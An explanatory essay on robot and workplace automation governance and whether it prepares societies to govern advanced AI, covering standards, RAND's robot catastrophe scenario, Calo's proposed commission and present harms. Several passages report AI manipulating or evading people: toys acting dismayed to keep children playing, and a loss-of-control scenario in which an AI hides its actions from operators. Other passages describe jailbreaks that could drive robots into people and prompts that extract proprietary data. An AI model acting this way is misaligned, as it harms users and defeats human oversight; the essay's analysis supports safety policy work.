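# Robot and Workplace Automation Governance as Preparation for Governing Advanced AI

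## What robot governance consists of and what could carry over to advanced AI

Robot governance consists of the safety standards, product law, workplace rules, accident investigations and ethics codes that societies use to control machines that move and act among people. Much of the same law covers workplace automation, since a warehouse robot is both a product and part of somebody's job. The older parts of the system were developed for factory machinery, and lawmakers and standards bodies have since extended or added to them to cover care robots, drones and self-driving cars. People disagree about whether this work also prepares a society to govern advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause severe, widespread harm.

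### The machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as an actuated mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks with a degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its task based on its current state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition excludes voice assistants and large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) because they have no body. The definition also excludes 3D printers, which move but take no account of their surroundings.

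The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the trade body that counts robots, defines an industrial robot, in ISO's wording, as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A typical example is the arm that welds body panels on a car line. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation, such as cleaning, delivery or care. Examples include a self-driving cart that carries linen through a hospital and a robot vacuum cleaner.

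Workplace automation is the use of robots or software to do, pace, assign or supervise tasks that workers did before. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while people continue to pick, pack and check goods. The work changes but nobody's occupation does, so employment statistics may not reflect this change. Automation can also involve software without robots. For instance, a program that chooses each picker's next item and sets the time allowed for it is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers.

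Embodied AI is a robot in which a learned, often general-purpose, AI model controls perception, planning or movement. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places such robots in the overlap between classical robots, which have little capacity to reason, and AI agents, which mostly have no bodies. One example is a household robot that can unpack groceries with little prior context. Some of these robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and predicts the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The paper also acknowledges that the name "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

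### How many there are

Factories operated 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. The world average is now 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, while South Korea has 1,066.

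The International Federation of Robotics tracks service robots by yearly sales, which don't show how many are still running. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts professional sales in 2025 at almost 250,000 units, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and consumer sales at 34.2 million, mostly household machines. Sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 cm, were about 7,000, and humanoids at work often still need a remote human operator. All the service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers whose make-up changes from year to year. The federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they are better read as minimums than as totals.

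None of these numbers measures how many robots run on a general AI model. Liu makes the same criticism of robot-density statistics and adds that direct data on robots that do are still scarce. Almost everything regulators have learned from robots so far has probably come from conventional ones.

### From roboethics to standards and law

Roboethics is the study of how people should design, sell and use robots, as distinct from giving robots morals of their own. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio most likely coined the word, and the first international symposium on the subject met in Sanremo in January 2004. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the participants into three groups: those who saw robotics as purely technical and denied having any ethical responsibility, those who cared about near-term questions such as compliance with existing conventions, and those who cared about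 long-term questions such as the digital divide. People in the field have therefore disagreed since its beginning about whether to focus on present or future problems. In 2007 the European Robotics Research Network, an association of laboratories, published a roboethics roadmap.

Three years later, Britain's research funding councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities convened a group of experts who drafted five principles of robotics. The group wrote them for the people who build and use robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of 1942 were orders to the robots themselves. Under the principles, robots are products that makers should design to be safe and secure, they should not deceive vulnerable users, and an identifiable person is always legally responsible for them.

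Principles like these are not binding, so the next step was to turn them into documents engineers could work from. In 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics and AI. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, drew on more than 250 experts for its guideline *Ethically Aligned Design*, and by 2023 its ethics initiative had led to six published standards, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for civil-law rules on robotics, and the EU has since adopted an AI Act and a new Machinery Regulation, both of which apply to robots.

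Winfield and Studley describe a stack in which ethics underpins standards and standards underpin regulation. This explains how the parts support one another, but as history it fits care and social robots better than factory robots. Britain passed its main workplace safety act in 1974, thirty years before Sanremo, and the act covered factory robots long before the word "roboethics" existed.

### Principles, benchmarks, standards, certificates and laws

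These words often stand in for one another in public debate, though the things they name differ a good deal in force.

| | What it is | Who makes it | What follows if a maker ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what people ought to do | Research councils, professional bodies, expert groups | Criticism |
| Benchmark | A standardised test for comparing machines | Researchers, competitions, public laboratories | No comparable score |
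| Standard | A consensus document with requirements, test methods, guidance or vocabulary | Expert volunteers working under BSI, ISO or IEEE procedures | Nothing, unless a law or a contract demands it |
| Certificate | An independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements | Certification bodies; for safety-critical systems, often a regulator | No permission to sell or operate, where the law requires a certificate |
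| Law | A binding rule | Legislatures, and agencies acting under their authority | Orders to stop, fines, prosecution |

The best-known benchmarks for mobile robots are the test courses of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which consist of ramps, stairs, doors and mazes. The institute builds them out of wood so that other laboratories can copy them cheaply. Winfield and Studley describe benchmarks as informal standards. Formal standards differ mainly in procedure, because a recognised body must review and approve them before publication.

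Standards are voluntary, as the British standard on writing standards states explicitly, but in practice it can be hard not to follow them. Britain's wiring standard, BS 7671, describes itself as "the most widely accepted way to demonstrate compliance" with the law on electrical installations. An electrician who departs from it has to show in some other way that the work is safe. European law formalises this arrangement through harmonised standards. If a maker follows one of these European technical standards, the product is legally presumed to meet the law. The maker still goes through conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows, before sale, that the product meets legal requirements.

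A standard can only play this part if it contains requirements that an assessor can check. ISO 13482, on personal care robots, sets safety requirements, and a companion document gives the test methods. BS 8611, on robot ethics, offers only guidelines, so an assessor has no requirement on which to pass or fail a robot. That may be one reason ethical concerns have affected finished robots less than the risks of crushing and collision have.

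Enforcement depends heavily on where the robot is. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) handles enforcement in British workplaces and also investigates industrial accidents. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates drones in Britain, where flying one without first registering and passing a theory test has been illegal since November 2019. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes of self-driving cars. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and a separate agency handles regulation.

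Oversight of robots is weakest in private homes, even though households buy far more robots than businesses do. A care robot in a nursing home arguably comes under the HSE. In a private house, general product-safety law covers the same robot at the point of sale, so Winfield and Studley slightly overstate the gap when they say it has no regulatory oversight at all. But they are right that no agency is responsible for finding out why a household robot hurt somebody.

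### What advanced AI adds

Robot safety work begins with a known machine, task and type of setting. Engineers list the hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimate the risk of each from the severity and likelihood of the harm. Where they can, they also give the machine a safe state, such as power off, in which it can no longer do harm. Every part of this process is harder to apply to advanced AI.

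One difficulty is general capability. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and manage a company's purchasing, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance, let alone the hazards of each. Another is the speed of copying. A robot maker has to build, ship and install every unit, whereas a model is a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can quickly start another copy with the same faults. Once a developer has published the file, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

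Liu argues that when many robots depend on one general model, an improvement could spread through software updates faster than any single sector's institutions can adjust. He treats this as a possibility because most embodied AI systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and site integration and safety certification slow the deployment of hardware. A fault in the shared model could presumably spread the same way.

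Governing advanced AI also means dealing with misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Traditional machine safety mostly addresses accidents, but misuse is becoming a risk for robots too. Perlo and colleagues review research showing that robots built on language models inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to disregard its safety limits. An attacker could use a jailbreak to drive a robot into people.

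Loss of human control is the remaining problem and has the least precedent in robotics. It means that a system pursues goals its operators did not choose, and they cannot correct or stop it because it hides what it is doing or runs on computers they cannot reach. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An emergency stop button can halt a welding arm, but software that runs in many places at once may have no equivalent.

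### What could carry over, and how to tell

Transfer means reusing a tool, legal power, organisation or skill for advanced AI that was first developed for robots. It helps to consider these separately because one can carry over without the others.

Tools are methods or devices, such as risk assessment procedures or the ethical black box, which records a robot's sensor readings, decisions and actions so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. They are easy to copy, and anyone may try them. Legal powers are granted by statute and extend only as far as its wording. For example, an HSE inspector can enter a factory and order a dangerous machine to stop, and other agencies can order product recalls. Organisations, such as standards committees and accident investigation boards, have staff, budgets and working relations with industry that take years to build. Skills belong to individuals,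 such as an inspector who has examined hundreds of robot installations and can spot what is missing from a maker's risk assessment. That skill might help her review an AI developer's documents, but her knowledge of guards and stopping distances would not.

Existing organisations have already taken on unfamiliar machines. Britain put its civil aviation regulator in charge of drones, and the NTSB, which investigates air accidents, extended its work to self-driving cars. The drone rules also needed new provisions, such as registration for hobbyists.

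Transfer succeeds if the reuse makes severe harm from advanced AI less likely, less serious or quicker to detect than it would otherwise have been. That comparison is demanding because aviation, medicine and nuclear power also have inspectors and investigators. If AI regulators take a method from aviation, its success is not evidence that governing robots was valuable. Transfer fails if nobody adopts the tool or power, or if adopting it makes no difference, and the loss is then mostly wasted effort. It does harm if people end up less safe than they would have been without it. A certificate that tests for the wrong thing could do this by creating false confidence. Path dependence, the tendency of early institutional choices to become hard to reverse and so to shape later ones, could also do harm if a badly suited body became established in place of a better one.

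The power to recall products could have any of these results. Suppose a regulator can order a robot maker to withdraw a faulty product, and a legislature extends that power to AI. It could work well against a service that runs on the company's own servers, perhaps better than it does for robots, because the company can cut off every user within hours. If the statute covers only products on the market, the power would not apply to a dangerous system that the developer uses only internally. And if officials rely on recall so heavily that they let a developer publish a model file without testing it first, they may learn of a danger only after people have downloaded thousands of copies that a recall order can't remove.

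Some researchers argue that governments should build standards, inspectorates and investigation boards for robots now, because they will need these institutions, and experience running them, when far more capable AI arrives. Others want robots governed because of the harm they do today to workers, patients and passers-by, and would want this even if advanced AI never came. Sceptics think that methods that work for robots will fail when regulators apply them to advanced AI, or will mislead people who rely on them.

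## The case for building institutions on robots now

The case for starting with robots has four premises. Different authors defend different premises, and the four together make a stronger argument than any one alone.

1. Institutions take years to build. A regulator needs a statute, a budget and people who understand the technology, and nobody can supply these in the middle of a crisis.
2. An industry's designs and standards are cheap to change while it is young, and costly to change once suppliers and customers depend on them.
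3. Robots fail visibly and, for the most part, one at a time, so regulators can learn from mistakes that a society can absorb.
4. The staff, legal powers and public trust that come from this work will still be there when the stakes rise.

If all of this is true, a government with ten years of experience governing robots will handle advanced AI better than one that starts from nothing.

### Acting while change is cheap

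The premise that acting later costs more is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it and other things depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma alone doesn't justify acting early, because early rules rest on poor information. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. Robots could ease the information problem, because their failures provide evidence about how autonomous machines go wrong, and that evidence is available before the most dangerous AI systems exist.

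Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) make Collingridge's point about cost for robots, without naming him, in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, contrasts robots with older computer-controlled machinery, where engineers often added network connections to existing control systems. They argue that robotics is still young enough for people to change its designs, standards and system architectures cheaply, but that these changes will become harder as robots spread and users form habits and expectations around them.

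Opportunities can also close for political reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) discussed AI policy in general rather than robots. It argued that the field was new enough for people to choose how to frame its problems and which instruments to use, but that this freedom would shrink as public perceptions and the interests of those involved became fixed. It also warned that shifting political moods could make progress much harder. The paper argued that current policy work may stay useful for longer than some people assume. Those people would rather wait because future systems may differ too much from today's for present rules to fit.

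### RAND's robot catastrophe

Vermeer and colleagues worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, gaining control of robots. They describe robots as the potential arms and legs of AI systems and expect them to vastly outnumber the officials meant to oversee them. An attacker who found a weakness shared by many robots could send them all new instructions. With AGI, the robots could carry these out intelligently, without a person steering each one. Millions of robots might then be "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

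The attacker could be a criminal who uses a household robot to threaten its owner, a terrorist group, a hostile state, or an AGI system that its operators no longer control. The report's most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks, while other hijacked vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an attack is and acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

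The scenario doesn't fit well with the premise that robots fail one at a time. Conventional robots mostly do, so people can learn from their failures while the harm is tolerable, but machines that share software could all fail together. This chance to learn may therefore last only until networked, general-purpose robots become common.

The report arranges its remedies in a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design, which means a robot should work reliably around people and, when it fails, go somewhere it can wait without causing harm, such as the side of a road. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and bans on the riskiest operations or combinations of features. Safe design depends mainly on responsible manufacturers, so the report proposes using the law to deal with irresponsible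 ones.

The cybersecurity principle of least functionality applies throughout the pyramid. It means giving a system only the functions its job requires. A robot that never has to pick anything up should have no hands, since a hacked Roomba can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. A robot's processor should be only as powerful as its task requires, partly because a robot that cannot run a large AI model is less useful to an attacker who has one. Anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it.

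They also offer sample rules, as illustrations rather than a finished code:

| Sample rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Software updates only at rest, over a wire, at an authorised charging station | Regular patching, no glitches in mid-task, fewer openings for hijackers |
| No wireless reception, except over an encrypted channel from an authorised controller | Prevents hijacking during operation, but lets a person steer a faulty robot away from danger |
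| Limits on speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) | A gardening robot does less harm if it runs into someone, and a care robot does not pinch the patient it lifts |
| Safe-shutdown modes | A failing robot avoids people first and critical infrastructure second, then goes to a safe area to await repair |
| Receivers for keep-away signals | A refinery can warn drones off |
| A beacon that broadcasts location and status | People and machines nearby can confirm that an approaching robot is harmless |
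| No AGI in the software that controls a mobile robot | The robot relies on narrow AI specialised for navigation and its task |
| No AGI building or downloading robot controllers without human authorisation | AGI cannot reprogram robots on its own |

The shutdown rule improves on a plain emergency stop because cutting power to a drone in flight is unsafe. Other rules leave security gaps. Wired updating makes it harder to hijack a robot during an update, but if an attacker had corrupted the manufacturer's own update, the charging stations would deliver it to every robot. An attacker would also want to control a receiver that can order any drone to land.

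Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. They suggest banning such robots in some sensitive settings and regulating them carefully elsewhere. They would also ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable, AGI-run robots for any civilian use. In July 2026 Massachusetts legislators were considering a broader measure. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, it would ban making, selling or using armed robots, with exceptions for the military and some other users.

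According to the report, the features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options for restricting combinations of capabilities. Bans would also be hard to enforce. Some manufacturers would ignore them, others would meet the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might struggle to keep up with the number of machines. Yet the report concludes that policymakers will probably not regret acting early. These findings are compatible if the drawbacks come mainly from restricting robots, and early action mainly means setting up an authority to decide on restrictions. However, the authority would avoid those drawbacks only while it restricted very little.

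The report cites the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Transportation Safety Board, the Transportation Security Administration and financial regulation as precedents for dedicated authorities, though it calls them imperfect. They show that specialised bodies can manage risk in a complex industry, but they are poor evidence that governments create them before a disaster. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the attacks of September 2001, and the Federal Aviation Administration after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1950s.

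The US government has since acted on part of the threat without a new institution. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-produced mobile robots from the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that the security assessment behind the decision cited an intruder who had remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The intrusion resembles the first step of RAND's scenario, though it is a long way from a coordinated attack. The ban covers even robot vacuum cleaners above a certain weight. It does not apply to existing products (National Law Review, *FCC Widens Tech Crackdown to Humanoid Robots and Power Inverters*, 2026), so robots already in people's homes are unaffected.

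The FCC used a list that Congress had created for communications equipment and services. Stix and Maas describe existing rules as "second-best tools" that may fit a new problem badly, though using them is often better than waiting for purpose-made ones. Officials could impose the FCC's ban quickly, but it fits the problem badly because it depends on where a robot was produced and doesn't cover an American robot with the same security flaw. The ban's economic cost soon became an issue too. In September, a House subcommittee advanced a bill to loosen the ban, but the full committee did not take it up at its next session (Neenan, 2026, *House Commerce Committee Clears Five Telecom Bills*).

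### Calo's robotics commission

RAND does not specify what a dedicated robotics institution would do day to day. Eleven years earlier, the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed one in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a paper for the Brookings Institution. He was mainly concerned about the government's shortage of expertise. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, some experts suspected the software. The US road-safety agency did not have the skills to check, so it asked NASA, whose engineers found no electronic cause. Calo argued that the government could not keep relying on NASA's engineers for problems like this.

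His other examples are of officials who misunderstood the technology. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term would have covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the definition. The aviation regulator at first tried to avoid the privacy problems of drones because its expertise was in safety. Each agency learned without knowing what the others had learned.

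Calo's proposed commission would start with a handful of engineers working alongside experts in law and policy. It would fund basic robotics research, advise other agencies and legislators, bring industry and the public sector together, and file briefs in court cases centered on complicated software. It would not make or enforce rules, at least at first, but Calo called it "the kernel of an agency" that could one day coordinate and regulate robotics. This is the clearest form of the preparatory argument, since the staff and knowledge would already be in place if the government later needed to give the commission more powers.

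Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedents to argue that Calo's proposed advisory body might grow despite his good intentions. Anyone who accepts the preparatory argument would welcome some growth, so the disagreement is partly over whether a larger agency would be a success or a failure. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized Calo's paper for not mentioning existing efforts such as the National Robotics Initiative and the White House's coordination work. Calo had conceded that existing bodies could hold the necessary expertise, but thought this would make less sense as robots became more important.

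The idea attracted follow-up work, including *Institutional Options for Robot Governance* (2015), but Congress has not created the commission. The closest proposal in 2026 is the National Commission on Robotics Act, which has versions in both chambers. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* describes an 18-member body that would close 18 months after delivering its final report. Its main purpose would be to keep the United States ahead in robotics, and Senator Todd Young, who introduced the Senate version, said it would help the country stay "ahead of China", according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026). Calo wanted to promote the industry too, but he also wanted a permanent store of expertise, which a temporary commission can't provide.

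A government that builds up expertise on robots can lose it before it is needed for advanced AI, so the case for starting now depends on keeping the staff. In August 2025, Calo criticised federal job cuts for weakening the oversight of driverless cars. "Reducing personnel is just stupid," he said (Tech Policy Lab, *Driverless vehicles need overarching, impartial regulation, Co-Director says*, 2025).

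### Public trust

Even a well-staffed regulator can do little if the public does not believe it. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) argue in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that ethical governance is necessary for trust but not sufficient. They define it as the processes, procedures, cultures and values that ensure the highest standards of behaviour. Their model is aviation, where people trust airliners partly because certification is tough and because investigators look into accidents thoroughly and in public. They propose a similar regulator and investigation branch for driverless cars, and expect investigations of robot accidents to build trust in much the same way.

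They also argue that an organisation claiming to practise ethical governance should publish a code of conduct with protection for whistleblowers, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of new products and act on the results, and show outsiders how it does all this. It should also be sincere about this, though they admit sincerity is hard to prove. They counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, seven of them that year, but found little evidence that any had changed practice.

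Winfield and Jirotka warn that people may reject a technology they do not trust, as many Europeans rejected genetically modified food in the 1990s. They cite EU surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the later survey, 82% of those with personal experience of robots viewed them positively, against 60% of those without. Familiarity may build trust, but people who already like robots are also more likely to seek them out. These figures do not show that people who trust a regulator on robots would also trust it on advanced AI. A reputation for honest investigation would plausibly help, but a regulator that mishandled a robot scandal would start its work on AI at a disadvantage.

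### Backing the same measure for different reasons

The preparatory argument has a practical advantage because people can support its recommendations without accepting it. Stix and Maas borrow a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases where people back the same measure without agreeing on why. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their historical examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters held very different philosophies. They also argue that divided experts have less influence, because policymakers start to treat them as competing interest groups.

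Robot governance offers many opportunities for people with different aims to support the same law without having to persuade each other. Suppose a legislature considers requiring robot makers to hand over a machine's recorded data after a serious injury. A trade union might support the law because it wants compensation for injured workers. Someone worried about advanced AI might support it because investigators would gain practice in reconstructing an autonomous system's decisions.

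Stix and Maas list several weaknesses of such agreements. People who never discussed their reasons may not know where the agreement stops, and it can break down suddenly when circumstances change. The union and the AI researcher could fall out if someone proposed spending part of the investigators' budget on software that doesn't cause injuries. A quick deal may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer something better. And if the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, they get neither an honest debate nor a usable rule. Stix and Maas therefore want these agreements tied to specific measures. They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

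### From robots to AI without bodies

The weakest step in the case is the one from governing robots to governing AI systems that have no bodies. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND do not take this step. They want to govern robots because advanced AI might come to control them, and their rules would limit what such an AI could do physically. That could be valuable in itself, but a system that breaks into a bank's network or helps someone design a weapon needs no robot, so limits on torque would not stop it. Supporters need a separate argument to show that robot institutions also prepare a society to govern those systems.

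Some of RAND's ideas would apply to software. Least functionality, for example, could mean giving an AI agent access only to the files and tools its task requires. But that idea came from cybersecurity, and the report's main precedents came from aviation, so AI regulators can use both without any experience of robots.

The FCC's ban shows how a power over robots can fail to cover AI models on their own. Its definition of a robot mentions AI model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but only as part of the software that controls the device. The listing denies new equipment the authorisation it needs for import, marketing or sale, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. Someone who downloads a model onto a computer they already own needs no new authorisation.

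Calo's proposal applies more widely because it concerns expertise. He wanted the commission to advise on stock-trading algorithms as well as drones, and the skill missing in the Toyota case was the ability to analyse complex software. The NASA engineers who supplied it had learned it on spacecraft, so this kind of skill can transfer between fields. Their success also shows that a government can sometimes borrow such skill without having a robotics agency, though Calo doubted it could do so indefinitely.

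Calo's legal argument gives less support to the idea that governing robots prepares us to govern advanced AI. The writer Cory Doctorow had said he could not think of a legal principle that applies to robots but not to computers. Calo answered that physical harm changes the law. If a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the owner generally cannot sue the maker, because US courts limit claims for purely economic loss. That limit does not apply when a glitch injures somebody. If Calo is right, many of the liability rules that courts develop for robots will not cover software that causes only financial loss. The rules should carry over more easily if Doctorow is right, but then there is less reason to start with robots.

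Winfield and Jirotka discuss robots and software together, but they concede that robots are easier to define, and therefore to regulate, than AI running in the cloud. They conclude that the governance of such AI needs more urgent attention, because it is harder to regulate and already in widespread use. A supporter of the preparatory case could instead take the difference as a reason to practise on robots, the easier problem.

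Members of Congress are also trying to write rules for advanced AI directly, without waiting for a robotics institution. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors of the House robotics commission bill, also co-wrote the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on the most capable AI systems. It would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-September 2026, so Congress could still create a lasting body for robots first.

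## The case for governing robots for the harm they do today

Someone whose mother lives with a care robot has reason to want rules for that robot, even if advanced AI never arrives. Some critics go further and claim that treating robot governance as a rehearsal for governing advanced AI would distort its priorities. One can accept that present harm is reason enough to govern robots without accepting this criticism.

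### Who argues for it

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a non-profit organisation based in The Hague, in December 2015. They were reacting to employers who gave people's jobs to machines that could not fully do them. The foundation wants designers to resolve ethical problems before production, and it supports laws to screen out unethical designs. Its first two reports covered sex robots (2017) and humanitarian drones (2018).

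In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey worried that care robots would reduce older people's contact with other humans, treat them as objects, watch them, restrict their liberty and deceive them. They also asked when an older person should control the robot. None of these problems requires a very intelligent machine. For example, a simple robot can take away a confused resident's freedom by blocking a doorway.

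In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), van Wynsberghe proposed judging a robot by its effect on a particular act of care. She compared a robot that lifts a patient by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears to do the lifting. Both protect the nurse's back, but a nurse wearing the suit still touches the patient and pays attention to them during the lift. Both machines could meet a standard that measured only force and speed, despite this difference in care.

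Workplace safety agencies usually start from a count of the people machines have hurt, and they can act on that count without a theory of advanced AI. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health opened a robotics research centre in 2017. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (2023) identified 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots.

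More than 30 scholars took a similar position after a 2023 seminar in Germany. Their paper, *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* (Moon, Cunha and colleagues), argues that responsible robotics is not a straightforward extension of responsible AI, because robots exert force and move through private rooms, and people tend to treat moving, goal-directed machines as social beings. If the paper is right, robots need rules of their own, but those rules are less likely to prepare anyone to govern AI without a body.

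### Injury and surveillance

In July 2016 a security robot weighing about 300 pounds knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, and ran over his foot, but he was not seriously injured. A year earlier, paramedics in South Korea freed a woman after a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair while she slept on the floor. Both incidents made the news partly because they were odd. Product regulators such as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission collect and investigate data on injuries from consumer products, including household robots. But no agency is dedicated to robot accidents, so it is hard to know how many less newsworthy accidents happen.

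Robots that run on general AI models may also cause injuries that limits on force would not prevent. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't understand that the glass will slide off and break. The robot could make this mistake while moving slowly and gently.

A robot can also harm people by recording them. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers in Venezuela, hired to label images for AI training, had posted pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner in private online groups. One picture showed a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, replied that the machines were not for sale and that the testers had agreed to data collection. But agreeing to help improve a vacuum cleaner is not the same as agreeing to let strangers abroad look at the pictures, and a resident cannot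 consent for a visitor.

Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can gather far more information than a fixed camera or microphone, and that researchers have got commercial robots to disclose proprietary information with simple prompts. Moon and colleagues want privacy rules to cover physical spaces as well as stored data. A rule about storage alone would not stop a robot from entering a bedroom when someone wants privacy.

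### Attachment and lost care

In December 2024 the American company Embodied told families that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working without the company's servers. Embodied had encouraged children to become attached to Moxie, and it gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown. The robots had not malfunctioned, but the company could no longer afford to keep the servers running.

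Some products also make it harder for a child to stop playing. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* and found that some acted dismayed when the user said they had to leave. Older people who are unfamiliar with robots may also mistake a robotic carer for a true companion, according to Tohoku University.

Attachment isn't always harmful, though. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents received the working seal, some the same seal with its robotic features off, and others their usual care. Residents with the working seal paid more attention to it than those with the switched-off one did to theirs. On some measures, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care. A ban on emotional robots would remove these benefits,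 so regulators have to distinguish comfort from dependence, which is harder than setting a speed limit.

Whether robots lead to neglect depends on how they affect staff time. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright observed a Japanese care home as it tried out several robots. Staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took up time they could have spent with residents. One resident refused to eat or go to bed without her Paro, a robotic seal, and staff had to supervise its use closely. Overall, the robots added to the staff's work. Wright studied only one home, and better machines might save time, but his findings show how a robot could reduce human care even if it replaces no carers.

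### Who is responsible

After a robot injures someone, the manufacturer, the owner and the user may each blame another. In 2008, an American patient suffered severe complications after prostate surgery with a da Vinci robot, in his surgeon's first such operation without supervision. A jury cleared the manufacturer, but in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Establishing that duty took nine years from the surgery, even though the robot makes no surgical decisions of its own.

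The problem is worse when the injured person lacks evidence. In the Palo Alto case, the boy's mother said the robot had not stopped, while its maker, Knightscope, said the robot had swerved and the boy had run backwards into it. Only the company had the sensor data. Moon and colleagues insist that responsibility always rests with people, never with the robot, and they list the reporting of irresponsible incidents as one of the gaps to fill. Their principle doesn't settle which person is responsible, and the injured person needs the records to establish that.

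### China's humanoid rules

China is now trying to address several of these harms with national rules. Its factories produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official expected more than 100,000 over the full year, according to Global Times. Manufacturers also sell robots as companions. In June, UBTech unveiled lifelike, silicone-skinned humanoids that can reproduce more than 20 emotional states, with premium versions priced at around $137,000 (Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent*).

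China's government released its first national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it. Its six parts range from basic standards to safety and ethics (according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa). The system is closer to a plan for which standards to write than a set of finished standards, although Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* described it as the country's first national standards for humanoids. In August, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was still proposing to draw up at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

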